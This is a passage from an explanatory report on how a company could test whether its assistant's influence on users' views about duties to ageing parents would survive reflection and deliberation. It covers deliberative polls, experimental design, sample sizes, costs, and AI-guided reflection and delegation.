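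The changes in opinion may not have lasted either. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, says that participants were more likely to moderate their attitudes in the short run, and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". However, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants' voting a year later differed significantly from the control group's, and attributes this to increased political engagement. If the company wants to use deliberated judgment as a standard for its users' views, it should check whether people still hold that judgment a year after deliberating.

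Much of the evidence on deliberative polls comes from the people who developed the method. *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, an article in Democracy Journal, calls the deliberative poll a practice "invented, and more or less owned and operated, by James Fishkin". The results may still be right, but independent researchers should try to replicate the most important ones.

### What people have deliberated about AI

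Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has also held deliberative polls on AI. In November 2025, it brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Six companies took part: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that participants met on an online platform, received balanced information, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit organizations vetted the briefing.

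Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardized ones. They wanted the agent to ask them about their culture instead of inferring it from their location or language. In the running case, this would favour an assistant that asks Ruth what her family expects of her over one that guesses from her surname. In these summaries, neither Meta nor the lab mentions a control group or gives figures for how far opinions moved, so it is hard to tell what effect the deliberation itself had.

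A second poll, in October 2025, did have control groups. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 people who did not deliberate, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 who did not. The participants discussed proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people, including their use in workplaces, health care and housing. The law does not cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and holds conversations.

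Participants in both polls judged what AI should do and how governments or companies should control it. So did the 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in an earlier forum with Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes that forum as being about the future development of chatbots and how they should interact with humans. A person can answer such questions without having used a chatbot. Testing whether an AI has already changed people's views for the better requires studying the people it changed. The lab's list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, contains no title that suggests a study of this kind. One may exist elsewhere, but the best-known deliberative polls on AI do not test an AI's past influence.

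If 500 people deliberated about whether assistants should mention duties to parents, most might say yes, as long as the assistant is open about it and gives both sides. That would help guide the company's next update, but it would not show whether users like Martin and Ruth hold their new views only because they have not yet heard the other side.

### Reading, thinking and talking

Someone who changes her mind during a deliberative poll has read a briefing, thought about it on the way there and talked with strangers for days. Surveys before and after the poll can't separate these influences. The company would like to know which of them matters, since sending people a briefing is much easier than bringing them together for a weekend.

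Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they received information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer think this is because the jurors did a great deal of "deliberation within", the private weighing of reasons, during the information phase. Goodin (2003) develops the idea in a book and suggests that people can carry out part of a public debate in their imagination. Ruth could ask herself what her brother and then her father would say about her decision, and answer each of them honestly.

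This was a single jury, and it received the information before the discussion. If the facts and the discussion would each have been enough to persuade a juror, whichever came first would appear to have caused the change, because she would already have changed her mind by the time the other came. The jurors also knew that they would have to discuss the issue, and people who expect to defend their opinions may think harder about what they hear.

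A field experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, suggests the opposite. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin, Green and colleagues, 2010) describes a deliberative poll held there on two local issues, airport expansion and revenue sharing between towns. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. Halfway through, both groups had received the same invitation and briefing and had talked informally with the same kinds of people, but only one had formally discussed revenue sharing. Any difference in opinion between the groups at that point therefore reflects the formal discussion. J-PAL, a research centre for randomized trials, reports in its summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, that the deliberations themselves drove most of the change on revenue sharing.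 The effect on the airport issue was smaller, probably because people had already heard and talked a lot about it.

By the same reasoning, discussion may have little effect on a user who has argued with her siblings about their mother for ten years, and a large effect on a 25-year-old whose parents are healthy. The experiment had only 133 participants, so its estimates are uncertain.

Fishkin and colleagues, citing the New Haven study and a later one, say that people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Gilens, however, found that single facts changed people's judgments about crime and foreign aid. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people received different kinds of information in different ways. Gilens told people one surprising fact shortly before asking for their opinion. The Australian jurors took in information as part of the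 jury's proceedings. People who receive a briefing by post may not read it. *Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007), which followed an Australian poll on a bill of rights, gives another reason to doubt that reading is the main cause of opinion change, since participants' exposure to information did not predict how much their attitudes changed.

The company could separate the effects of reading, private thought and discussion by adding them one at a time for randomly chosen groups. In an invented example, 40% of users who receive nothing agree that children owe their parents more care than most people give. Agreement is 43% among users who read a briefing, 46% among those who also spend an hour writing down what each member of their family would say, and 48% among those who do both and then discuss the question. Reading and private thought would each account for three percentage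 points, and discussion for two. Because each effect may depend on what came before it, some users should discuss the question before they see the briefing. For the full comparison, the company should also find out who read the briefing.

### Do discussions push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes a divided society more divided. Under his "law of group polarization," members of a group tend to move further in the direction the group already leaned. Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes.

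One reason group discussion can make people more extreme is that they hear more arguments for one side. Suppose a group knows nine arguments for stronger duties to parents and three against, and each person arrives knowing two or three of the twelve. After an hour, everyone has heard all twelve, and each person can reason sensibly from them and still become more extreme. The other reason is social comparison. People adjust their views to fit in with their friends and allies, while those who disagree fall silent.

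A third reason to expect trouble is that people who already support a side tend to argue against unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence without much scrutiny. Psychologists call this directional motivated reasoning, and it could make people more extreme even when they hear both sides.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that these mechanisms depend on how the discussion is organized. The briefing, the moderators and the experts correct the balance of arguments, and confidential surveys weaken the pressure to conform. People also reason more carefully when they want to be accurate, and they are more likely to want this when they expect to explain their reasons and think their judgment will matter, as they do in a deliberative poll. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The Dallas results fit this reply,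 and so does a large randomized experiment by researchers outside Fishkin's team. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) developed a way to measure persuasion within small groups and found that deliberation produced persuasion rather than polarization.

This is a good answer to the claim that discussion always drives people apart. It doesn't refute Sunstein's argument about ordinary conversation, and Fishkin and colleagues accept that his argument applies most clearly to unstructured talk. It also applies imperfectly to the company's case. In Dallas, a random group of 13 usually contained both Republicans and Democrats who could speak for their own side. A group of 13 users of the updated assistant might all have heard the same arguments from it. They would then hear the other side only from the briefing, the moderator and the experts, and their discussion could strengthen the assistant's influence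 instead of testing it.

### A two-by-two experiment

To test the influence itself, the company needs to vary two things independently: whether people use the updated assistant, and whether they deliberate. This gives four groups. Write $A_{ED}$ for the share of a group that agrees with the view, where $E$ is 1 for exposed users and 0 for unexposed ones, and $D$ is 1 for people who deliberate and 0 for people who don't. The assistant's influence is then

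$$\text{without deliberation: } A_{10} - A_{00}, \qquad \text{with deliberation: } A_{11} - A_{01}.$$

The experiment would go like this:

1. The company recruits a random sample of users who agree in advance to give up a weekend if it invites them, and surveys their views on duties to parents.
2. A computer gives half of them the updated assistant for three months, while the other half keep the old one.
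3. The computer then invites half of each group to deliberate. The rest carry on as before.
4. Everyone answers the survey again in the same week, including those who dropped out or did not turn up, as far as the researchers can reach them.

The company needs to recruit people before the exposure begins, because inviting only those still using the assistant after three months would miss people who had left in annoyance. Asking in advance whether people are willing to take part also makes the groups comparable, since those who would give up a weekend may differ from those who wouldn't.

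Here are two invented results. The name of each describes where the people who deliberated ended up.

| | Meeting in between | Same destination |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor deliberating | 40% | 40% |
| Exposed only | 55% | 55% |
| Deliberated only | 48% | 54% |
| Exposed and deliberated | 50% | 56% |
| Influence without deliberation | 15 points | 15 points |
| Influence with deliberation | 2 points | 2 points |

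As with the briefings, it matters which group moves, because the gap between exposed and unexposed users shrinks by 13 points in both results. In the "meeting in between" result, the unexposed users rise by 8 points and the exposed users fall by 5. In the "same destination" result, the unexposed users rise by 14 points and the exposed users, who are already there, rise by 1.

The "meeting in between" result supports a mixed verdict. Fewer exposed users hold the view after deliberation, so the assistant seems to have moved some people further than they would go after hearing the other side. But people who used only the old assistant accept the view more often after discussion, so they may have been giving too little thought to their parents. The company might have the assistant keep discussing the subject, but less one-sidedly.

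The "same destination" result is better news for the company, because it means the assistant moved opinion to roughly where a balanced discussion would have moved it. This is evidence against the claim that the update gave users a view they would reject after thinking it through and talking it over. But it isn't evidence about the assistant's methods, so Ruth's complaint about being steered would still stand.

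The gap could also remain after deliberation, as it could after a briefing. If the four figures were 40, 55, 42 and 57%, the influence would be 15 points with or without deliberation. To find out why, the researchers would have to look at what the assistant told people and ask those people for their reasons.

Exposed users in the "same destination" result can get some credit even though they hardly changed their minds, because deliberation can confirm a view as well as change one. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* quotes an argument that casual opinions deserve a "deliberative discount", which people should lift once the opinions have survived serious discussion with good information and opposing arguments. On this account, a view that an exposed user still holds on Sunday evening has become a considered judgment, but only with respect to the arguments and facts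 that came up. If Martin's false belief about his father's condition never came up, the weekend has not tested it.

### Why neither result proves the view right

Suppose the company gets the "same destination" result, with 54% and 56%. A supporter of strong family duties could cite this agreement as corroboration only if the assistant and the discussion were independent of each other, and they may share errors. The assistant learned from what people have written, and the participants grew up among people who say similar things. If most people in their society assume that daughters will do most of the caring, the assistant and the participants may both fail to question this. They may also both overlook what an old man loses when his children move away, if people there prize independence and mobility.

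The "meeting in between" result gives the company a reason to doubt that users' approval of their new view would last, which is useful to know whether or not the view is correct. The result doesn't show that the view is wrong, because discussion may have weakened a correct view. For example, several participants may have felt guilty about their own parents and welcomed reasons to stop. Nor does it show that the truth lies somewhere around 49%, since the percentage measures how many people agree, not how strong the duty is.

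Opposite changes can also cancel out within these totals, so the company should compare the groups by family situation too. A remaining gap of 2 points may be due to chance, because a comparison across four groups needs many more participants than an ordinary survey.

The researchers should wait until after the final survey to tell exposed participants about the update and ask whether they endorse the change as well as the view. If people learned about the update before they deliberated, some of the change would be a reaction to the disclosure. The researchers could also ask the unexposed deliberators whether they would accept such an influence, since they have now thought hard about the subject.

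### Who should sit at the same table

The company also has to decide whether exposed and unexposed users should deliberate together. If they do, they will influence each other. For example, Daniel, who has used the updated assistant, might tell his group a story he learned from it and change the minds of three people who have never used it. The gap between exposed and unexposed users would then shrink because the assistant's arguments had reached both groups, but it would look as if discussion had corrected the influence.

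Separate groups prevent this, but they can create the problem that Sunstein describes, since all the exposed users at a table may have heard the same one-sided arguments. Using both arrangements would be best. Most participants would deliberate in groups of only exposed or only unexposed users, with a thorough briefing and experts from several sides, and their answers would supply the data for the experiment's four cells. Others would deliberate in mixed groups. If exposed users change their answers much more in mixed groups than in separate ones, hearing from people outside the assistant's influence had an effect that the briefing could not produce.

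A few precautions would help in either case. Moderators should not know which groups are exposed, because they might steer a group that they thought an AI had misled. Participants should not use the assistant during the weekend, or should at least let the researchers see whether they consulted it in the evenings. The researchers should also account for the groups when they calculate the uncertainty of their results, because the opinions of thirteen people who have talked together for three days are no longer independent.

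### When the unexposed group is no longer unexposed

The design so far assumes that the updated assistant does not influence unexposed users outside the experiment. This is realistic for a test before release, but not once millions of people use the update. Those people talk to their siblings about their parents, write posts about what they have learned and turn down jobs abroad, so someone who still has the old assistant may change her mind because of the new one without ever using it.

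This spread makes an influence look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of people would agree with the view without any contact with the update, and 55% of exposed users agree with it. If the view spreads from exposed users to their friends and raises agreement among unexposed users to 47%, the measured influence drops from 15 points to 8. If it spreads until agreement is 55% everywhere, the measured influence is zero, even though the assistant has raised agreement by 15 points across the whole society.

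The spread can also produce a misleading "same destination" result. Suppose unexposed participants have already heard the assistant's usual arguments from friends before the weekend, and the people who wrote the briefing used the assistant to draft it. The unexposed deliberators reach 54% agreement, close to the exposed users' 55%. The company concludes that people would have reached this view without its product, but some of the assistant's influence was repeated in the deliberation. Agreement would also have risen since the release in the group that neither used the update nor deliberated. That rise might be a sign of the problem, but other events could also have caused it.

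The best protection is to run the experiment before the general release, while an unexposed group still exists. The company could also release the update place by place, in random order. It could also vary the share of users who receive the update in each town, with none in some towns and three-quarters in others. If 40% of users agree in the towns without the update, and 46% of unexposed users agree in the towns where most people have it, then about 6 points have spread from one person to another. If 57% of exposed users in those towns agree, a comparison within the towns would put the assistant's influence at 11 points, while the full difference from the towns without the update is 17.

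Even with random assignment by town, the update can influence people in the comparison group, since Ruth's brother may live in another town and people in different towns read the same websites. Random assignment by country would reduce this problem, but there are few countries to compare, and they differ in their ideas about what children owe their parents. If several companies train their models on similar material and the models all begin to mention ageing parents, people who avoid one company's update will meet the same emphasis in other assistants. The experiment can then still estimate what this update adds to everything else people hear from AI, but not what they would have thought without any AI, so the company should keep the surveys it took before the release.

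## What these measures cost, and whether AI can make them cheaper

A thumbs-up takes a user about a second and costs the company almost nothing. The two-by-two experiment would take each person who deliberates a weekend and the organizers months of work. Before choosing a measure, the company needs to know how much each judgment costs and how many it would take to answer its question.

### What the money pays for

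Involve's *Frequently asked questions* gives an indicative budget for a local citizens' assembly in the UK, in which about 50 people spend 32 hours learning, discussing and deciding:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Inviting and selecting participants, their gifts and travel | £20,000–30,000 |
| Expenses of experts and advisers | £500–1,500 |
| Venue, food and accessibility | £7,500–15,000 |
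| Preparation, including briefing materials | £15,000–25,000 |
| Running the meetings, mainly facilitators | £20,000–30,000 |
| Report and contact with participants | £3,000–6,000 |
| Total | £66,000–107,500 |

The gift is about £75 a day, or less than £10 an hour for an eight-hour day. Participants therefore bear part of the cost themselves, since many of them could have earned more in that time.

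National assemblies also need a permanent secretariat. Scotland's Climate Assembly cost £1,966,777, excluding the time of existing government staff who helped, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers* (2023). The secretariat accounted for 45% of this total, and gifts, travel and subsistence for members and conveners accounted for 9%. For Ireland's assembly on gender equality, the Citizens’ Assembly's *Procurement and Costs* lists €229,021 for recruitment, facilitation and note-taking and €92,955 for members' travel and expenses, excluding salaries.

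Recruitment is hard because a random sample includes people who would rather stay at home. Interviewers went door to door to recruit for the first large American deliberative poll, held in Austin in 1996. Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016) reports that 72% of the people they contacted took part in the interview and half of those went to Austin, for an overall response rate of 36%. The organizers hired someone to milk a cow for one participant while she was away. Recruiters for the 2019 poll in Dallas called some voters up to four times.

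A deliberative poll needs repeated surveys of the participants and a control group, but not a report of recommendations. In a later survey about the election, NORC reached 463 of the Dallas deliberators (89% of those who had completed the original study) and 710 of the control group (84%), according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*. A company that wants to know whether its users' judgments last a year has to pay for this tracking and should recruit more people than it needs at the end.

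### The price of one judgment

Helena, the organization behind the Dallas poll, raised about $3 million for it, according to The New York Times' *These 526 Voters Represent All of America*. The Austin poll cost between $3.5 million and $4 million. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* puts the Irish assembly on gender equality at more than €1.5 million. Dividing each total by the number of participants gives these prices:

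| Event | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Local assembly (Involve's budget) | about 50 | £1,320–2,150 |
| Dallas, 2019 | 526 | about $5,700 |
| Austin, 1996 | 459 | $7,600–8,700 |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | 99 | over €15,000 |

Online text discussions are at the cheap end. For an experiment described below, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, paid people $20 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, plus a $2 bonus for the most active quarter, which averages about $10.50 per person. At the same hourly rate, a ten-minute survey would cost $3.33. These amounts include only payments to participants, not researchers' salaries, whereas the figures in the table cover most of what the organizers spent.

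The price of an event is easier to justify if the event covers many questions. Each person in Dallas rated 47 proposals, so each considered answer cost about $120. The company has one main question, about duties to parents, so it could hold a shorter event. It could also share a weekend with other organizations, though participants would then have less time for each question.

### How many people a test needs

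Suppose 50% of unexposed users and 55% of exposed users would hold the new view after deliberating. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people it needs in each arm, meaning each of the groups it compares, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

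The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.50$, the result is about 1,560 people per arm.

People who deliberate together influence one another, so ten people at one table supply less information than ten who have never met. The intra-group correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between tables. With $m$ people at each table, researchers have to multiply the sample by

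$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For tables of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and the company needs about 2,260 people per arm. Both arms deliberate, for a total of roughly 4,520 people. That would cost about $26 million at the Dallas price, or about $47,000 in payments at the online rate.

Real forums are much smaller. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* gives a typical range of about 200 to 466 participants, with the upper figure coming from Austin, and WITF's *175 Pennsylvanians meet in Philadelphia with goal to guide state policy* (2025) describes a recent forum of 175. If the company split 500 deliberators equally between exposed and unexposed tables of ten, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, but would probably miss a 5-point difference.

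Adjusting for people's answers to the starting survey can reduce the number of participants needed. If their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes 49% of the variation. It can't remove the variation that the tables create, because that arises during the discussion. The multiplier falls from 1.45 to 0.96, so the company needs about 1,500 people per arm instead of 2,260.

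The two-by-two experiment needs even more people, because it compares the assistant's influence with and without deliberation. This comparison, called an interaction, contains the sampling error of four percentages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 3,840 people in each of the four cells, or more than 15,000 in total. Interactions are often smaller than the influence itself. If the assistant moved opinion by 5 points and deliberation removed half of that, the interaction would be 2.5 points, and the company would need four times as many people. A much smaller study would be enough only if the interaction were large. For example, if deliberation reduced an influence of 15 points to 2, the company would need about 570 people per cell.

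By comparison, the company could detect a difference of half a percentage point in the thumbs-up rate with about 157,000 ratings per arm, each from a different user, which a popular assistant could collect quickly. But a larger sample only reduces random error. Another million immediate ratings of the two chatbots in Liang and colleagues' online shop would have confirmed very precisely that their ratings were nearly equal, but would not have shown which one was misleading people.

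### Time and drop-out

Even a few minutes of reflection can make participants drop out. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) gave British and American adults a series of decisions, including a choice between two magazine subscriptions and a moral dilemma about a runaway train. It randomly assigned them to four arms, three of which had access to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5.

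| Arm | Median time | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 5 min 59 s | 1,301 | 94% |
| Optional chat | 7 min 20 s | 1,285 | 83% |
| Required chat | 9 min 49 s | 1,301 | 70% |
| Required chat that prompts reflection | 9 min 48 s | 1,221 | 65% |

In the last arm, the chatbot was instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers. Participants in this arm took about four minutes longer than those with no chatbot, and their completion rate was 29 points lower. Most of the extra time and dropout came from the compulsory chat. Participants had to send at least one message before each answer and wait up to ten seconds for a reply, and the arm with ordinary advice took just as long and lost nearly as many people.

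To end up with 1,560 people in the reflection arm, the company would have to start with 2,400, compared with about 1,660 in the arm without a chatbot. The larger problem is that the people who stay may differ from those who leave, as the Behavioural Insights Team found. The team therefore calculated worst-case limits, called Lee bounds. It removed people from the arm that had kept more of its participants until both arms had kept the same share, choosing whom to remove once to make the result as high as possible and once to make it as low as possible.

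Applying the method to the question about parents shows how much harm this drop-out could do. Suppose 50% of those who finish without a chatbot agree with the new view, as do 55% of those who finish the reflection. To match the completion rates, a researcher has to remove 31% of those who finish without a chatbot. Agreement among the rest is 28% if everyone removed agreed with the view, and 72% if none of them did. The effect of reflection could therefore be anywhere from a 17-point fall in agreement to a 27-point rise, and a larger sample with the same drop-out would not narrow that range. The Behavioural Insights Team likewise warns that several of its results could shrink or reverse under the worst assumptions.

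Li and colleagues avoided unequal dropout by giving every arm a task of the same length. People who did not reflect watched an unrelated seven-minute video, so they could also drop out from boredom or fatigue. Of 1,465 recruits, 1,173 finished, and dropout did not differ significantly between arms. The company should copy this design, even though it means paying a group to watch a video, because it protects the comparison far better than a few hundred extra participants would.

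The Behavioural Insights Team also found that prompting reflection did not reliably remove the effect of luck on people's choices. Participants imagined being a taxi driver who takes the route with the lower risk of delay. Without a chatbot, the share who would switch to the riskier route next time was 32 points higher after an unlucky trip than after a good one. Direct advice cut this gap to 10 points, but prompting reflection did not change it significantly. This matters for hindsight ratings because a user who regrets good advice because of bad luck may still regret it after answering a chatbot's questions.

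### Private reflection guided by an AI

Li and colleagues used AI to prepare people for a discussion, following Goodin's idea that much of deliberation happens in a person's head. Participants read a short neutral briefing on one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some talked with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, following fixed instructions, and the rest watched a video. They then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

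The researchers scored each group's discussion for how well people justified their claims, how respectfully they treated counterarguments, and similar qualities. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. The written exercise did not detectably improve scores. The chatbot's benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups without opposing views had similar discussions after all three kinds of preparation.

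A better discussion doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgment, and the study did not measure whether people's final opinions were more accurate or more stable. It did track how far opinions moved on a seven-point scale:

| Preparation | Average movement during preparation | Average movement by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written exercise | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

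The answers of people who watched the video shifted by 0.24 points even though they weren't asked to think about the policy, so some of the movement is inconsistency between one answer and the next. By the end, all three arms had moved about equally far and in similar directions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people and only brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway.

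This is reassuring for a company that adds the chatbot to a human discussion, but less so for one that wants to save money by dropping the discussion, because the private stage would then be the last. After that stage, 13.8% of the chatbot's users had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral about the policy, compared with 6.4% of those who had watched the video. Nobody knows whether those switches would have lasted without other people to talk to.

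### A model of one person's judgment

Another way to save money is to interview a person once and have a model apply her standards to many cases. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law tried this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent collect apples on a grid it shared with three others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. GPT-3.5 guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to each person, suggested others she might consider, and asked her to respond. It then asked about a case where its prediction was uncertain. The whole conversation became the instructions for a language model that judged new cases on her behalf. The other nine did the same for dilemmas facing a self-driving car.

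The dialogues took about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. In the first study, the resulting models matched participants' own later judgments 68% of the time, using a score that gives both kinds of verdict equal weight, compared with 59% for a version without reflective dialogue. In the second, the figures were 65% and 53%. However, a small conventional model trained on 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79% in the second study, so the dialogue was not the most accurate method when people could label more cases.

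For the company, such a model could read thousands of Ruth's possible conversations and estimate which kinds of influence she would endorse. But an accuracy of 68% weakens the signal. If the model is equally likely to be wrong in both directions, a true difference of 5 points between exposed and unexposed users shrinks to

$$(2 \times 0.68 - 1) \times 5 = 1.8 \text{ points.}$$

The company would then need almost eight times as many judgments to detect it. Judgments from a model are cheap, so this may be acceptable, but the calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same for both groups. If the model judges people who talk like the assistant more accurately, its errors could create a difference between the groups or hide one.

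The interviews raise another doubt, because several participants reconsidered what respect meant after reading the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be one. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the model may have become more accurate partly because they had learned to use the features it proposed. If an assistant has already changed Ruth's idea of what she owes her father, a second model that changes it again is a poor way to find out what she thinks of the first change.

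### Larger dialogues, AI delegates and simulated people

Meeting online saves the cost of travel and hotels. Helena's *America in One Room Pennsylvania* explains that, after Dallas, the same organizers held several events on an AI-driven platform from Stanford. But the venue and the meetings account for only about 42% of the cost in Involve's budget. Even if software replaced both, the company would still have to find participants, write a balanced briefing and deal with advisers. The saving grows with the number of participants, because a briefing for 5,000 people costs little more to write than one for 50.

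The Collective Intelligence Project goes further and drops the fixed discussion group. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions about AI and democracy, added their own views and voted on one another's ideas. The format reaches far more countries than a weekend event could. Its organizers say it is not a representative poll, since participants need reliable internet access and 67% of them were under 35. Voting on a stranger's idea also tests a person's reasons less than having to answer the stranger. The format would be a good way for the company to collect arguments about family duty from many cultures before writing a briefing.

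*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate in place of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins debates, writes an opinion for her and ranks statements that other agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the statement with the broadest support. The user can correct anything her agent has written.

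The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745 within a debate, while opinions based on a new interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. These results are consistent with agents often expressing the model's usual view of a topic instead of their users' views. But similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misrepresents its user, and only 33 opinions came from new interviews.

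Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Leaving an opinion unrevised doesn't show that the user approved of it, because many users may never have read what their agents wrote.

Delegation also leaves out the part of deliberation that the company wants to study. Ruth's agent might hear a good argument from the agent of someone who nursed a parent for ten years, but Ruth would not hear it. Low and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell from the site whether delegated deliberation changes the people it represents. Few people seem to want the service. In the Global Dialogue, only 9.5% said they would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place.

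The cheapest substitute is to simulate the respondents with a language model. A researcher gives the model a person's age, family situation and earlier survey answers, and asks how that person would reply. Ten thousand such replies cost very little. Low and colleagues say simulations can help test hypotheses about a population but can't show how a specific individual would respond. The people being simulated also can't see or correct what the model attributes to them.

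Sampling formulas give a false sense of precision when the respondents are simulated. If the model overestimates how strongly daughters feel about their parents, ten thousand simulated daughters will repeat the error, and the calculated margin of error will still be tiny. A simulated Ruth also can't endorse anything on the real Ruth's behalf, because endorsement has to come from the person herself. The company can use simulations to find confusing questions and gaps in its briefing, then give the improved versions to real people.

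### When an AI guides the reflection

All the substitutes that rely on AI are circular in the same way. The company wants to know whether users would accept the assistant's influence after reflection, but an AI that guides the reflection influences them too. If both AIs learned from similar material, they may have the same slant, and the second could lead users to approve of the first one's influence.

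The guide could influence Ruth without arguing for anything. "How would your father see this decision?" is a fair question, and Goodin would probably recommend it. But a guide that always asks about her father, and never asks what she would tell a friend in her position, draws her attention to one side of the decision. The Behavioural Insights Team's moral dilemma experiment suggests that questions alone can affect people's judgments. People are much more willing to approve of diverting a train to save five people than of pushing someone in front of it. The gap was about 71 points without a chatbot and 56 with one that prompted reflection, although that chatbot was instructed not to tell people the answer. The researchers think it may have led people to notice how similar the cases are. Others would say it led them to overlook a real moral difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because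 some participants dropped out.

In the company's experiment, a slanted guide could make the assistant's influence wrongly appear harmless. Suppose 40% of unexposed users and 55% of exposed users hold the new view before reflecting. After they reflect with a guide that shares the assistant's emphasis, the figures are 53% and 56%. The gap has fallen from 15 points to 3 because the guide has briefly exposed the first group to the same influence. The company could mistake this for evidence that careful thought leads users to the assistant's view.

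The company could use a guide built on another developer's model, but Habermolt gives reason to doubt that this would help. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as the site's own agents did, with an average similarity of 0.747. That measure doesn't capture which side the opinions favoured, so models might still favour different sides on family duty. The company could test this by randomly assigning users to guides from several developers. Different verdicts would show that the guide affects them, but matching verdicts could mean either that the models are all neutral or that they all have the same slant.

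The same caution applies to scoring. Li and colleagues used one model, Google's Gemma, both to guide the reflection and to score the discussions that followed. They report high reliability after comparing its scores with those of another Google model and having people check a random sample of 108 messages. The scores would be more convincing if people who didn't know which groups had talked to the chatbot scored a larger share of the discussions.

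A fixed script gives every user the same written questions, so critics can inspect each word and propose changes. It also can't adapt to a user's weak points. But the written exercise in Li's experiment was similar, and it did not improve the discussions. It also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, by 0.14 standard deviations. People thinking alone can end up collecting reasons for what they already believe. The result doesn't rule out scripts in general, because the written exercise removed the conversation as well as the AI's freedom to choose its questions. Researchers could test a script that a chatbot or a person reads aloud, with a few permitted follow-up questions.

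The company could let an AI guide most participants and randomly assign the rest to human moderators with the same briefing. The difference between the two groups' results estimates how much the AI guide changes people's judgments, and researchers can use it to correct the larger sample. Human moderators have biases too, but those biases don't come directly from the model under test.

Having humans moderate a subsample of the groups is the best of the three remedies, but a small subsample can miss real differences. With 2,000 people in AI-guided groups of ten and 200 in human-moderated ones, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 or 13 points. If the guide moved everyone by 5 points, the company would probably miss it. To check whether the guide hides the gap between exposed and unexposed users, the company has to compare that gap under both kinds of moderator.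 That comparison tests another interaction, so it needs still more people. The money that AI saves on moderation should therefore go first toward a larger human-moderated subsample.

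## Bias toward articulate respondents

Unlike a thumbs-up, a more considered verdict requires users to read, write or talk, whether a person or an AI guides them, and some people find this much easier than others. Ruth and Nadia both answer a survey question about why they hold their new view. Ruth writes 200 words about need, fairness between siblings and what she would want at eighty. Nadia writes, "He's my dad." They may have thought equally hard and hold the view equally firmly. If the company treats the longer answer as the more reflective one, it measures writing skill along with endorsement.

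Fluent people can gain extra weight at four stages of a study, and each distorts an estimate of AI influence differently. Suppose half of the users write and speak easily, and the update raised agreement with the new view by 4 percentage points among them and by 12 among the rest. Its true average influence is then 8 points.

- Taking part and finishing: reflection tasks lose many participants, and people who find writing a chore may leave first. If four-fifths of those who finish are fluent, the estimate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points. If the update had moved fluent users more, the estimate would be too high instead.
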